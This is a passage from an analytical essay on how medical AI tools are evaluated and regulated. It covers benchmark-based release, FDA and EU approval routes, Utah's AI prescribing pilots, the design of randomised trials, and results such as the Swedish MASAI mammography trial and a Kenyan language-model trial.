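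If the system helped prevent deterioration, the accuracy of its alerts would be harder to monitor. Suppose 13 of the 25 daily alerts are true, but the team treats five of those patients so promptly that they never deteriorate. The records will show only 8 true alerts out of 25, or 32 per cent instead of 52. A manager who relied on these records might switch off a system that was working well.

### Release on benchmark results

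Kimmelman and London objected that at the end of phase 1 there is no finished ensemble for a regulator to license. A benchmark score is evidence from an even earlier stage, because benchmarks don't involve live patient care. A company that sells a tool based on its benchmark results leaves its customers to find the limits within which it works.

This can be wasteful. Suppose a company sells the alert system to 200 hospitals with the low threshold as the default, and each takes 90 days to discover that the medium one works better. Staff at each hospital would reach about 7 fewer true alerts a day during that time, for a total of about 126,000 missed across all 200. If one hospital had done the search first and published the result, it would have missed about 630. The comparison is unfair to companies that help customers with the settings, and some hospitals would still need a different threshold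 because their staffing differs, but most of them would have started closer to the right one.

There is a reasonable case for early release. Software logs what it does, a company can change a setting in every hospital overnight, and ordinary care includes patients a trial might exclude. Formal testing is also slow and expensive. A Berlin team that worked on software for choosing stem cell donors estimates in *Addressing the translation gap in SCT donor selection* (Higgins, Reschke and colleagues, 2026) that bringing it to market would have cost €12–15 million and that one clinical study could have taken three years or more. Transplant practice changes so often that a model trained on old cases may be out of date by the time a study ends.

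Delay can also lead to deaths. If the alert system would prevent one death a month in each of the 200 hospitals, a three-year delay would result in 7,200 preventable deaths. But that assumes the system works. Suppose only one in three such tools is this good, and each of the others causes one death every two months in each hospital by distracting staff. Releasing a tool three years early would then prevent an average of 2,400 deaths and cause the same number. The argument against delay therefore depends on how often promising tools turn out to help, which nobody can learn from benchmark scores.

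Early release also provides less evidence than its supporters tend to assume, because a log records what happened after each alert but not what would have happened without it. If hospitals installed the system in random order, a few each month, those still waiting could serve as the comparison group. This would cause little delay, because a company can rarely install a product in 200 hospitals at once. The company would have to agree to this before it started selling, while it still had a reason to cooperate. Higgins and colleagues also suggest designing the tool so that its users have an incentive to enter and share patients' outcomes.

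### What regulators require

In the United States, most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the company shows the FDA that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route, as IDx-DR did, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval. None of these routes automatically requires a randomised trial. US law also excludes some decision-support software from device regulation if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so the hospital's own committees may be the only check on that software.

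London cites an analysis of public documents on 130 AI devices that the FDA approved up to 2020. All but four appeared to have been evaluated only on retrospective data. None of the 54 high-risk devices seemed to have had a prospective study, and for 93 of the 130 there was no sign of testing at more than one site. So most had passed, at best, the first of the five stages. The FDA's list had grown to more than 1,200 devices by 2025, and the proportions may have changed. Companies may also have done further tests that do not appear in the public documents.

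McCradden and colleagues report that regulators have started to ask for more clinical evidence but, as of 2023, had not specified how companies should gather it. This allows sensible variation, since a program that measures bones faster needs less evidence than one that decides who gets intensive care. But it also lets a company choose the easiest study the regulator will accept.

In the European Union, diagnostic or treatment software usually needs approval from a notified body, an organisation that a member state designates to assess products. The company must submit a clinical evaluation, which can draw on published studies and data from equivalent devices. EU law generally requires a new clinical investigation only for implants and devices in the highest risk class, with some exceptions. Once its rules for medical devices take effect, the EU's AI Act will add duties on training data,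 documentation, human oversight and monitoring for medical AI that needs a notified body's approval, but it will not require a randomised trial.

Neither system requires a company to go through the five stages in order. Regulators decide whether the company may sell the tool for a stated use. Hospitals then decide whether to run a silent trial or a small live study, often with little money for either.

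### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah has tried a more gradual kind of permission. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree to adjust a state rule for one AI product for a limited, supervised period. It needs the cooperation of the agency that regulates the industry (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Frequently Asked Questions*). In autumn 2026 the state used this power to let software from Nolla Health issue initial prescriptions for acne.

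Utah's AI prescribing pilot has three stages of physician review, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it is issued. For patients 101 to 500, the software prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards, every day. After that, physicians review a sample once a week. Patients pay from $4.99 a month. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) adds that the pilot is limited to adults and to topical treatments such as creams, and excludes severe acne. The software chooses from preapproved treatments using photographs of the face and structured clinical data.

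The first stage resembles a small live study with a strong safeguard. It can reveal unsuitable choices that a physician recognises from the same information, with little risk to patients. DECIDE-AI does not cover the later stages of the pilot, because it was written for software that supports a human decision.

Five hundred patients are enough to detect common problems but not rare ones. If a serious reaction affected one patient in 100, the chance of seeing at least one case would be 63 per cent among the first 100 patients and over 99 per cent among 500. If it affected one in 1,000, the chance among 500 would be only 39 per cent. These figures assume that patients report the reaction, but the physician reviewing the prescription might never hear about it.

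Physicians' agreement with the software is a surrogate endpoint, because it doesn't show whether the patient's skin improved. Nolla says that licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its recommendations in real cases. At that rate, they would disagree in up to four of the first 100 cases. Those disagreements could be minor, such as over the strength of a cream, or serious, such as over whether the rash is acne. A physician who sees the software's choice first may also approve a treatment they would not have chosen independently.

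The published stages include no comparison with patients who see a doctor in the usual way. The pilot therefore cannot show whether the software does better or worse than ordinary care, or whether it reaches people who would otherwise have gone untreated, the benefit Nolla emphasises. Excluding patients with severe acne is sensible, but it means the pilot will not show where the software stops being useful. Moving to the next stage after a fixed number of patients is a weak test unless the state has also decided which results would stop the pilot.

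Weekly samples may be too small to catch a moderate error rate quickly. Suppose the software issues 200 prescriptions a week, two of them wrong, and a physician checks 20. The chance of seeing a wrong one in a given week is about 19 per cent. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warned in May that designs like this make human review "episodic rather than continuous". Episodic review is normal for a drug that has passed its trials, since no regulator reads every prescription. The criticism is stronger here because sampling begins after 500 patients, without a trial to test whether the software benefits them.

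An earlier Utah pilot shows why it matters who approves each stage. In January 2026 the state agreed to let the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions with AI. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and about 10 per cent after that, according to Mondaq's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that incidents in the pilot so far ranged from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk", based on comparisons between the software's outputs and clinicians' decisions. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in an April letter that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Nolla, by contrast, worked with the medical board before its launch.

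The state's permission is narrower than a drug licence. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) lasts 12 months, disclaims endorsement of the product, and forbids Nolla to use its terms of service to escape liability for harm. Federal law still applies. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the software is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA permission before the pilot began. Utah approved two more pilots at about the same time, for prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy. According to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026), all three could eventually deliver care without human review.

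### Why developers stop early

Regulators are only part of the reason so few tools go through all the stages. London argues that the incentives in medical AI favour what he calls shallow development. Researchers get grants and publications for new models, so many teams build models for the same task and few take one to prospective testing. Only about 23 per cent of papers on machine learning for health used more than one dataset, compared with about 80 per cent in computer vision. Hospitals often treat AI development as quality improvement rather than research, which makes rigorous studies less likely.

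Developers also tend to choose problems that the available data can address, and hospitals collect many of their records for billing. London describes hospitals that used predictions of patients' future costs to decide who should get extra care. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same predicted cost, so the system gave their needs lower priority. The system may have predicted costs correctly, in which case further tests of its accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

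Higgins and colleagues found a similar mismatch of incentives in their own project. They estimated that a useful model for choosing stem cell donors would need data from about 60,000 transplants, with a plausible range of 28,000 to 206,000. No single hospital performs that many, but most major American health-care providers were announcing budgets of around $50 million each to develop their own AI, which discouraged them from pooling data.

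London recommends that funders reward longer collaborations and pay for data collected to answer clinical questions. He also wants AI tools labeled by maturity, from basic science through proof of concept and confirmatory testing to monitoring, with the uses that nobody has validated listed. Such labels would make it harder to present a benchmark result as proof of benefit. But the missing trials would still need funding, and a hospital under pressure to adopt AI could still buy an immature tool. The labels would have more effect if insurers or public health systems refused to pay for tools below a certain level.

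### Licensing general-purpose models

Some people want governments to license powerful general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, before companies release them. The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an "FDA for algorithms" in 2017. At a US Senate hearing in 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for an agency to license the most capable models, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested a safety review like the FDA's. These proposals are attractive because they would require companies to produce evidence before exposing the public to risk.

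The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that licensing would be hard to enforce as training became cheaper, and would concentrate the industry in a few companies. The enforcement problem has no close parallel in medicine, because making and distributing a drug on a large scale is difficult to hide. But medicine does have a similar problem with concentration, since the cost of trials already favours large drug companies.

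Kimmelman and London's account suggests a further difficulty, because a drug licence covers a particular use, but people use the same general-purpose model to write software, discuss their symptoms and plan holidays. A regulator could test the model for a few severe dangers, such as help with making weapons, and refuse a licence if it failed. That would be closer to a toxicity test than to a confirmatory trial, since passing would not show that the model was useful for any particular purpose. A company selling the model for prescribing acne cream would still need evidence about that use.

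## What randomised trials of AI tools can show, and what they have found

A drug trial randomly assigns patients to take the drug or not. In most trials of AI tools, the software advises a clinician rather than treating the patient directly. The clinician may follow the advice, ignore it or misread it, and the patient benefits only if the advice changes what the clinician does. Researchers therefore have to choose whether to randomise patients, clinicians or whole sites, such as clinics and hospitals.

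| Unit | What chance decides | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Whether the clinician sees the tool's advice about this patient | Researchers can compare each clinician's work with and without the tool | Clinicians may apply what they learn from the tool to all their patients |
| Clinician | Whether a clinician has the tool at all | Clinicians in the comparison group learn less from the tool | A few unusually good clinicians can distort the result |
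| Site | Whether a clinic or hospital adopts the tool | The trial includes changes in how staff work together | Sites differ, and few trials can include many of them |

Randomising clinicians is risky if there are only a few of them. Genin and Grote describe the "physician effect", the influence that a particular doctor has on patients' outcomes apart from the treatment being tested. Of the seven AI trials that the cardiologist Eric Topol counted in 2020, five enrolled between four and eight clinicians each. Suppose a trial has three senior and three junior doctors and randomly assigns the tool to three of the six. Two of the 20 equally likely allocations put all the seniors in one group and all the juniors in the other, so there is a 10 per cent chance that the trial compares seniors with juniors as well as the tool with no tool.

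Experience also affects how doctors respond to advice. Genin and Grote cite a study of dermatologists using software to diagnose skin cancer. The less experienced ones tended to accept the software's answer even when they had been very confident of a different one, and they benefited significantly. Experienced dermatologists benefited only slightly. They rarely abandoned a confident diagnosis to agree with the software, and when they did, the software was usually wrong. A trial with mostly junior doctors would therefore make this software look more useful than it would be to a department of experienced dermatologists.

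Genin and Grote prefer to assign patients to doctors first and then randomise each doctor-patient pair. Every doctor treats some patients with the tool and some without it, so differences in skill cancel out. The drawback is contamination, which occurs when the comparison group gets some of the benefit of the intervention. Here it occurs because doctors cannot set aside what they have learned from the software.

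### How many cases a trial needs

It takes a very large trial to test advice that clinicians often ignore. A common rule of thumb for the number of cases in each arm is:

n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

Here p is the average success rate of the two arms and d is the difference between them. A trial of this size has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of d. If a tool raises the share of correct decisions from 80 to 90 per cent, p is 0.85 and d is 0.10, so each arm needs 16 × 0.85 × 0.15/0.01, or about 200 cases.

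If clinicians follow the tool in only three cases out of ten, the share of correct decisions rises to just 83 per cent. With p at 0.815 and d at 0.03, each arm then needs about 2,700 cases. The trial has to be 13 times as large, mainly because the formula squares the difference. Contamination has a similar effect. If clinicians with the tool are right 90 per cent of the time, but those without it pick up enough from their colleagues to reach 84 per cent, each arm needs about 500 cases instead of 200.

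Randomising clinicians further raises the number of cases needed, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Researchers allow for this by multiplying this number by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ measures how similar their results are. With 90 patients per clinician, even a ρ of 0.0056 gives a design effect of about 1.5, so a trial that would have needed 2,700 cases per arm needs about 4,000.

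### Blinding, comparators and endpoints

Doctors usually know whether software is advising them, which can change how they work. Genin and Grote discuss the "John Henry effect", named after a railway worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill. Doctors in the comparison group may try harder because they want to beat the machine, which would make the tool look less useful than it is. Doctors who have the tool may become more vigilant, or relax and leave the work to it.

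Pu Wang and colleagues tried to prevent this in a trial of software that spots growths in the bowel during a colonoscopy. For the comparison group, they built a sham system that put alerts on harmless things such as bubbles and wrinkled tissue. In both groups, a senior colleague watched the alerts on a separate screen and used a laser pointer to show the operating doctor where they were, so the doctor could not tell which system was running.

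Genin and Grote commend the aim but think the design probably exaggerated the software's benefit, because it compared doctors who had help with doctors who had misleading distractions. They suggest several alternatives. A person in another room could generate the alerts for the comparison group, although the trial would then compare software with human help. Adding a third group with no help would show whether either kind of help is better than none. Alternatively, every doctor could have the software, and the trial could randomise how often it intervened.

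Researchers may not always want to blind the doctors, because in ordinary use doctors will know they have the software, and their reactions to it are part of its effect on patients. Reactions that wear off are a more serious worry. In the first few weeks, doctors may concentrate harder than usual or not yet know when to trust the tool. Later they may learn to ignore it or come to depend on it. Genin and Grote recommend running trials for longer than a few weeks and tracking how the difference between the groups changes. Over many years, junior doctors who rely on software might never develop the expertise of the seniors who took part in the original trial, and an ordinary trial would be much too short to detect this.

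Researchers can still blind the people who measure the results, which avoids most of these difficulties. They also need a comparator that resembles what the hospital would otherwise do. Comparisons between software and doctors have limited relevance if doctors will be using the software, but they can at least correct exaggerated claims. In one randomised trial, software for diagnosing childhood cataracts was less accurate than senior consultants, although an earlier test on stored cases had found an advantage for AI.

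Choosing an endpoint is harder for software than for a drug, because the software's advice affects health only through later decisions about treatment. Diagnostic accuracy is quick to measure but is only a surrogate endpoint. Genin and Grote want researchers to find out whether and how the advice changed doctors' decisions. Without that information, a hospital that gets a null result cannot tell whether the advice was poor or the staff ignored it.

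Even a well-randomised trial can mislead if researchers drop some patients from the analysis. When Google tested a program for diabetic eye disease in 11 clinics in Thailand, the program rejected more than a fifth of the images for poor quality, often caused by bad lighting. Clinics asked those patients to come back another day. Suppose 1,000 patients in a trial are assigned to this program, it rejects the images of 200, and none of them return. An analysis of the other 800 would omit the people the program failed to help. An intention-to-treat analysis avoids this by counting all patients in the group to which they were randomly assigned.

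### Equipoise, consent and fairness

Trials of AI tools, like drug trials, need clinical equipoise, which means that experts are uncertain which treatment is better for patients. *The ethics of clinical trials* presents equipoise as the prevailing answer to the worry that some participants will get the worse treatment. Experts can be uncertain whether even a very accurate model will help patients, because accurate tools have often failed to do so, and it is therefore not necessarily wrong to deny the model to half the patients in a trial. The sham colonoscopy alerts are harder to defend because nobody was uncertain whether misleading alerts would help, and Genin and Grote object that the alerts exposed patients to unnecessary risk.

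Consent is a problem because patients usually can't see the software. *Ethical standards for AI clinical trials* points out that ethics committees often treat AI trials as minimal risk and waive consent, so patients may take part without knowing it. The paper argues that researchers should at least tell patients if the AI may affect decisions about their care, which seems reasonable. Asking every patient in a large hospital for full consent could make some trials impossible, and those who agreed might not be typical, but giving notice takes little effort. Clinicians are also participants, since the trial measures their work, and they may feel unable to refuse if their employer is running it.

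A trial's fairness depends partly on who takes part. If researchers chose only clinics with good cameras and fast internet, they would learn little about how well an AI tool works for poorer patients. *Ethical Considerations in the Design and Conduct of Clinical Trials* reports interviews with people who worked on trials of autonomous AI for diabetic eye screening, including the first funded by the US National Institutes of Health. They agreed that the usual principles of research ethics apply, but were unsure how to select participants fairly or measure a tool's value to society. In *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, a panel of experts agreed that researchers should assess performance across populations and settings and consider cost, access and follow-up care. Follow-up care matters because finding disease does little for people who cannot get treatment.

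### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence for an AI tool in medicine probably comes from MASAI, a Swedish mammography trial. Ratti and Zuchowski cite its early results on 80,033 women. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report results from the completed trial, covering 105,934 women randomised between April 2021 and December 2022.

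In the comparison group, two radiologists read each woman's mammogram, as is normal in Sweden. In the other group, software marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, using the software reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent and led them to find 29 per cent more cancers.

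The main endpoint was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than others, so a good screening programme should have few of them. The AI group had 82 (1.55 per 1,000 women) and the comparison group had 93 (1.76 per 1,000).

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is not much worse than the old one. The researchers decided beforehand to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20 per cent higher with AI. The observed rate was 12 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The AI method passed because the whole interval was below the 20 per cent limit, though only just, and the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Non-inferiority is still a valuable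 result when the new method needs much less of the radiologists' time.

The difference in sensitivity looks more impressive, at 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without. Specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, as calculated from the published figures. The AI group therefore had about 76 more cancers found at screening, but only 11 fewer interval cancers in the following two years.

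Some of the other 65 or so may be slow-growing cancers that the next screening round would have caught, in which case the women were treated earlier. Others may never have caused illness, so treating them would have been unnecessary. Chance could also explain part of the gap. The sensitivity calculation counts all of these cancers as successes. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), which is encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report this comparison only descriptively. Results from later screening rounds and, eventually, deaths from breast cancer would help distinguish between these explanations. Many Swedish regions have already begun using AI in screening, however, so keeping a comparison group may become difficult.

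### A language model in Kenyan clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested a large language model during real consultations at 16 clinics that Penda Health, a private company, runs in and around Nairobi. Most consultations there are with clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask. The tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check what the officer typed into the patient's record. It displayed a green, yellow or red signal with suggestions, which the officer could ignore.

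The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers rather than patients, because an officer could not realistically switch between working with and without the tool. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants who did not know which officers had the tool phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. A panel of family physicians, also unaware of the groups, decided which patients had experienced treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis.

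Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) in the comparison group. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant (the confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher).

The raw figures point slightly one way and the adjusted ones the other, which is unusual. This is probably because randomising 103 officers left the clinics unevenly divided between the two groups. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the comparison group, while another contributed 90 and 585. The adjustment is sensible, but an estimate that depends so heavily on it deserves some caution.

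The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers aimed to recruit 9,000 patients to detect a fall in failures from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The rule of thumb gives about 2,400 patients per arm, or roughly 7,900 altogether after allowing for a design effect of 1.5 and a 10 per cent loss of patients. But halving the failure rate was ambitious, since many patients get worse for reasons that a better consultation cannot change. The adjusted results correspond to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. To detect a fall of that size, from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent, the researchers would have needed about 33,000 patients even if none dropped out. Agweyu and colleagues report an estimate of more than 100,000 for detecting modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths.

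Officers often did not follow the tool's advice fully. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised a red alert, and rated its advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92 per cent of them. The officers followed the advice fully in 20 per cent of cases and partly in 57 per cent. The experts thought the officer's response was justified in only 28 per cent. If the experts were right, much of the tool's potential benefit never reached the patients, as in the sample-size example. However, the experts were judging from records, which may have left out things the officer in the room knew.

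Experts did rate the recorded diagnoses, treatment plans and notes more highly when officers had used the tool. But officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so better records do not necessarily mean better care. Other measures of care hardly changed. Officers with the tool were no more likely to prescribe antibiotics correctly or to diagnose high blood pressure, and patients in both groups were equally satisfied. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

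An earlier study of an almost identical tool in the same network, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), reported 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. The two results are compatible, because most errors in primary care may not lead to treatment failure within 14 days. But someone who saw only the earlier study would probably have expected the tool to improve patients' outcomes noticeably.

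Contamination between the groups may have hidden some of the tool's benefit. Officers in both groups worked in the same buildings and could talk to one another, and a configuration error briefly gave some of the comparison group access to the tool. The clinics also already had regular audits and feedback, so they may have had less room to improve than clinics elsewhere. The researchers attributed no serious adverse event to the tool and call it safe, but they acknowledge that the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

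Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda Health, and OpenAI had given the company computing credits and technical advice. The null result makes it less likely that these interests biased the main finding.

### Members of the public using chatbots

How people use advice remains a problem when no clinician is involved. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to choose what to do, on a scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might be responsible. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website.

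When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions directly, the models on average named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. These people were significantly worse than the comparison group at naming conditions, and no better at deciding what to do.

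The transcripts show where information was lost. A relevant condition came up in 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, depending on the model. In the rest, the model lacked the right information or misinterpreted it. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out something important. Information was also lost after the model had given a useful answer. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and people were poor at picking the right one. Small changes in wording also mattered. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar terms, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

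Bean and colleagues then replaced the human participants with patients simulated by a language model. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, far more often than real people did. The simulated results also did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. Developers who test a medical chatbot only on simulated users may therefore misjudge its weaknesses.

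The study's participants earned £2.25 for reading about an imaginary illness. Someone who was actually ill might describe their symptoms more carefully, or be too frightened to. The researchers collected the data in 2024, and current models are much more capable. They may ask better questions, which could reduce the losses, but only another trial with real users could show by how much.

Tests of a model and tests of its users have also given different results outside medicine. Language models had outperformed experts on written benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered randomised trial, with independent judges, of whether such models helped 153 novices in a physical laboratory. Access to the models made no significant difference to whether participants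 completed a core set of tasks. A trial of this size could miss a moderate benefit, and the result applies only to models available in mid-2025. But the trial measured the models' effect on people's performance, which benchmarks cannot do, and the same design can be used with people who are not patients.

### Simulated cases

Some of the most striking claims for medical AI come from studies without patients. Microsoft's MAI-DxO works through a case by asking questions and ordering tests, with the answers taken from a written record. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, reported that it correctly diagnosed up to 85 per cent of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while 21 doctors managed about 20 per cent. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out that the doctors were all generalists and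 had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues.

Those restrictions make the contest a poor guide to how the system compares with doctors in ordinary practice. The result is still strong evidence that the system can diagnose from a record, and a good reason to test it on patients, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen in a clinic. In a simulation, every question gets a usable answer, whereas real patients forget symptoms or leave them out. A simulated case also ends with the diagnosis, so it can't show whether the patient would have had the right treatment anyway. In ordinary practice, a generalist might refer a baffling case to a specialist, which earns no credit in a contest that scores only the generalist's own diagnosis.

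In the Kenyan trial, experts judged most of the model's red alerts to be sound, but patients did not clearly do better. MAI-DxO may be more accurate than that tool, and doctors might follow it more often, but a randomised trial is needed to find out how much patients would benefit.

### What reviews of the trials have found

*Clinical impact and quality of randomized controlled trials* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 65 randomised trials, 37 of traditional statistical tools and 28 of machine learning. It found no benefit in 25 of the 65, or 38.5 per cent. This figure is often repeated as the share of AI tools that did no better than standard care, but it covers both kinds of tool. The machine learning trials had positive results more often than the others. Among trials with a low risk of bias, this advantage shrank for deep learning and disappeared for other kinds of machine learning.

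Later reviews have found higher rates of success. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) covers 86 trials. The newest review, *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026), covers only heart and circulatory disease but includes trials found as late as April 2026.

| Review | Trials | Positive main result | What the trials tested |
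|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 65 | 62% | Prediction tools, more than half of them traditional statistical models |
| Han and colleagues | 86 | 81% | AI across medicine, mainly its effect on diagnostic yield or performance |
| Ong and colleagues | 31 | 71% | AI in cardiovascular care, mainly its effect on steps in the process of care |

The reviews cover different kinds of tools and diseases, so comparing their results doesn't show that AI tools improved from one review to the next. A trial can also be positive without showing that patients were healthier. In one that Ong and colleagues count as positive, AI guidance reduced the typical time needed to take a set of heart ultrasound images from 267 seconds to 151, which is useful to a busy clinic. Only 7 of the 31 trials had a low risk of bias, and about two-thirds followed patients for less than a year.

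There is some evidence that AI tools benefit patients. Ong and colleagues pooled comparable trials and found that tools which help doctors interpret images reduced major cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks, by 26 per cent (confidence interval 4 to 42 per cent). Apps and similar tools lowered patients' systolic blood pressure by about 3 points. However, Ong and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence across all outcomes as low or very low.

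The two trials of AI stethoscopes in the review had very different results. In Nigeria, researchers screened 1,195 women for weakness of the heart muscle related to pregnancy, and the stethoscope roughly doubled the odds of finding it. In Britain, a trial covering 1.55 million patients tested training staff to use AI stethoscopes in routine care. The rate of new heart failure diagnoses was 6 per cent lower with the stethoscopes, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two trials do not contradict each other, because they involved different patients and conditions. But their results are what one would expect if a tool has high efficacy when researchers make sure that staff use it, and low effectiveness when its use depends on a busy clinic. The British trial also accounts for 92 per cent of the nearly 1.7 million patients in the review, so that total exaggerates how much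 evidence there is for the other tools.

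## Where AI systems differ from drugs, and which medical comparisons fit better

Ratti and Zuchowski concede that machine learning developers cannot adopt the procedures of clinical translation, or even the intervention ensemble, unchanged. How much developers must adapt them depends on how software differs from drugs, and each difference weakens an inference that doctors routinely draw from drug trials. Doctors also rely on vaccines, laboratory tests and operations, and some of these resemble AI systems more closely than drugs do.

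### Products that change between versions

Aspirin is the same molecule it was a century ago, so old trials of it are still useful evidence. AI developers, however, may revise a product every few months. Suppose a developer releases a new version every six months during a two-year trial. If the hospitals install each version as it appears, the result is an average over four versions. If the researchers keep the first version throughout, the result may describe a product that is no longer sold. In either case, a positive trial alone does not show that the current product works.

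A drug's effect can change even when its molecule doesn't. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, much as changes in patients or practice can make a locked model less accurate. But the influenza vaccine is a better match for software, because the product itself changes. Manufacturers review its strains every year on the advice of the World Health Organization. Regulators do not demand a new trial of whether each year's version prevents flu, since nobody could finish one before winter. They rely on earlier trials of the same type of vaccine, checks on the new product, and studies of who falls ill during the season. An update can still fail, as in the winter of 2014–15, when the dominant virus had drifted away from the vaccine strain and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated the vaccine's effectiveness at only 19 per cent.

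The FDA has a comparable arrangement for software, called a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and if the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without a new application. The plan should describe the changes, set out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The FDA recommended these contents in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and kept them in the current version of that guidance (2025), issued the following August. An international forum of regulators has since finalised its own principles for such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

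Suppose a company sells a chest X-ray program for one make of scanner and wants to add a second. In its plan, the company would specify which new images it will collect, how accurate the retrained model must be on separate test images, and how it will inform users. In the 2024 text, the FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes, and they must keep the device within its intended use, so the company could not use the plan to turn a pneumonia detector into a cancer detector. The company also has to state whether people or software will make the changes, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

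Immunologists have fairly good reasons to expect this year's vaccine to behave like last year's. Retraining, however, can change a network's output on any image, including those the old version classified correctly, so the company has to test every update. Even then, quality can slip gradually. If a plan allows each update to be up to one percentage point less sensitive than the version before, eight updates could each pass and together lower the sensitivity from 90 to 82 per cent. Comparing every update with the version that went through the trial would prevent this. Similarly, when a company claims that its product is equivalent to a rival's device that has a change plan, the FDA requires it to compare the product with the version of the device that existed before any changes under the plan.

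A trial of one version can therefore support later versions, if tests link them to the version in the trial and staff use them in the same way. That link is harder to maintain when the manufacturer builds on someone else's language model. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to a summary by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency would hold the device manufacturer responsible for evaluating the finished product. The FDA asked how manufacturers could detect and respond to updates by the model's supplier, for example through contracts or technical controls. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that performance may also drift without any distinct change that would trigger a new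 test.

### Hospitals that record care differently

A drug that helps patients in Sweden will probably help similar patients in Ohio, because their bodies work in much the same way. Software that works on one hospital's records is less likely to work on another's, because hospitals differ in the tests they order, the equipment they use, how promptly nurses record temperatures and which codes clerks assign.

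The best-known example is a sepsis model from Epic Systems, whose software many American hospitals use for patients' records. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that in tests by outside researchers, the model's area under the curve ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. One possible reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alert based on the order adds little.

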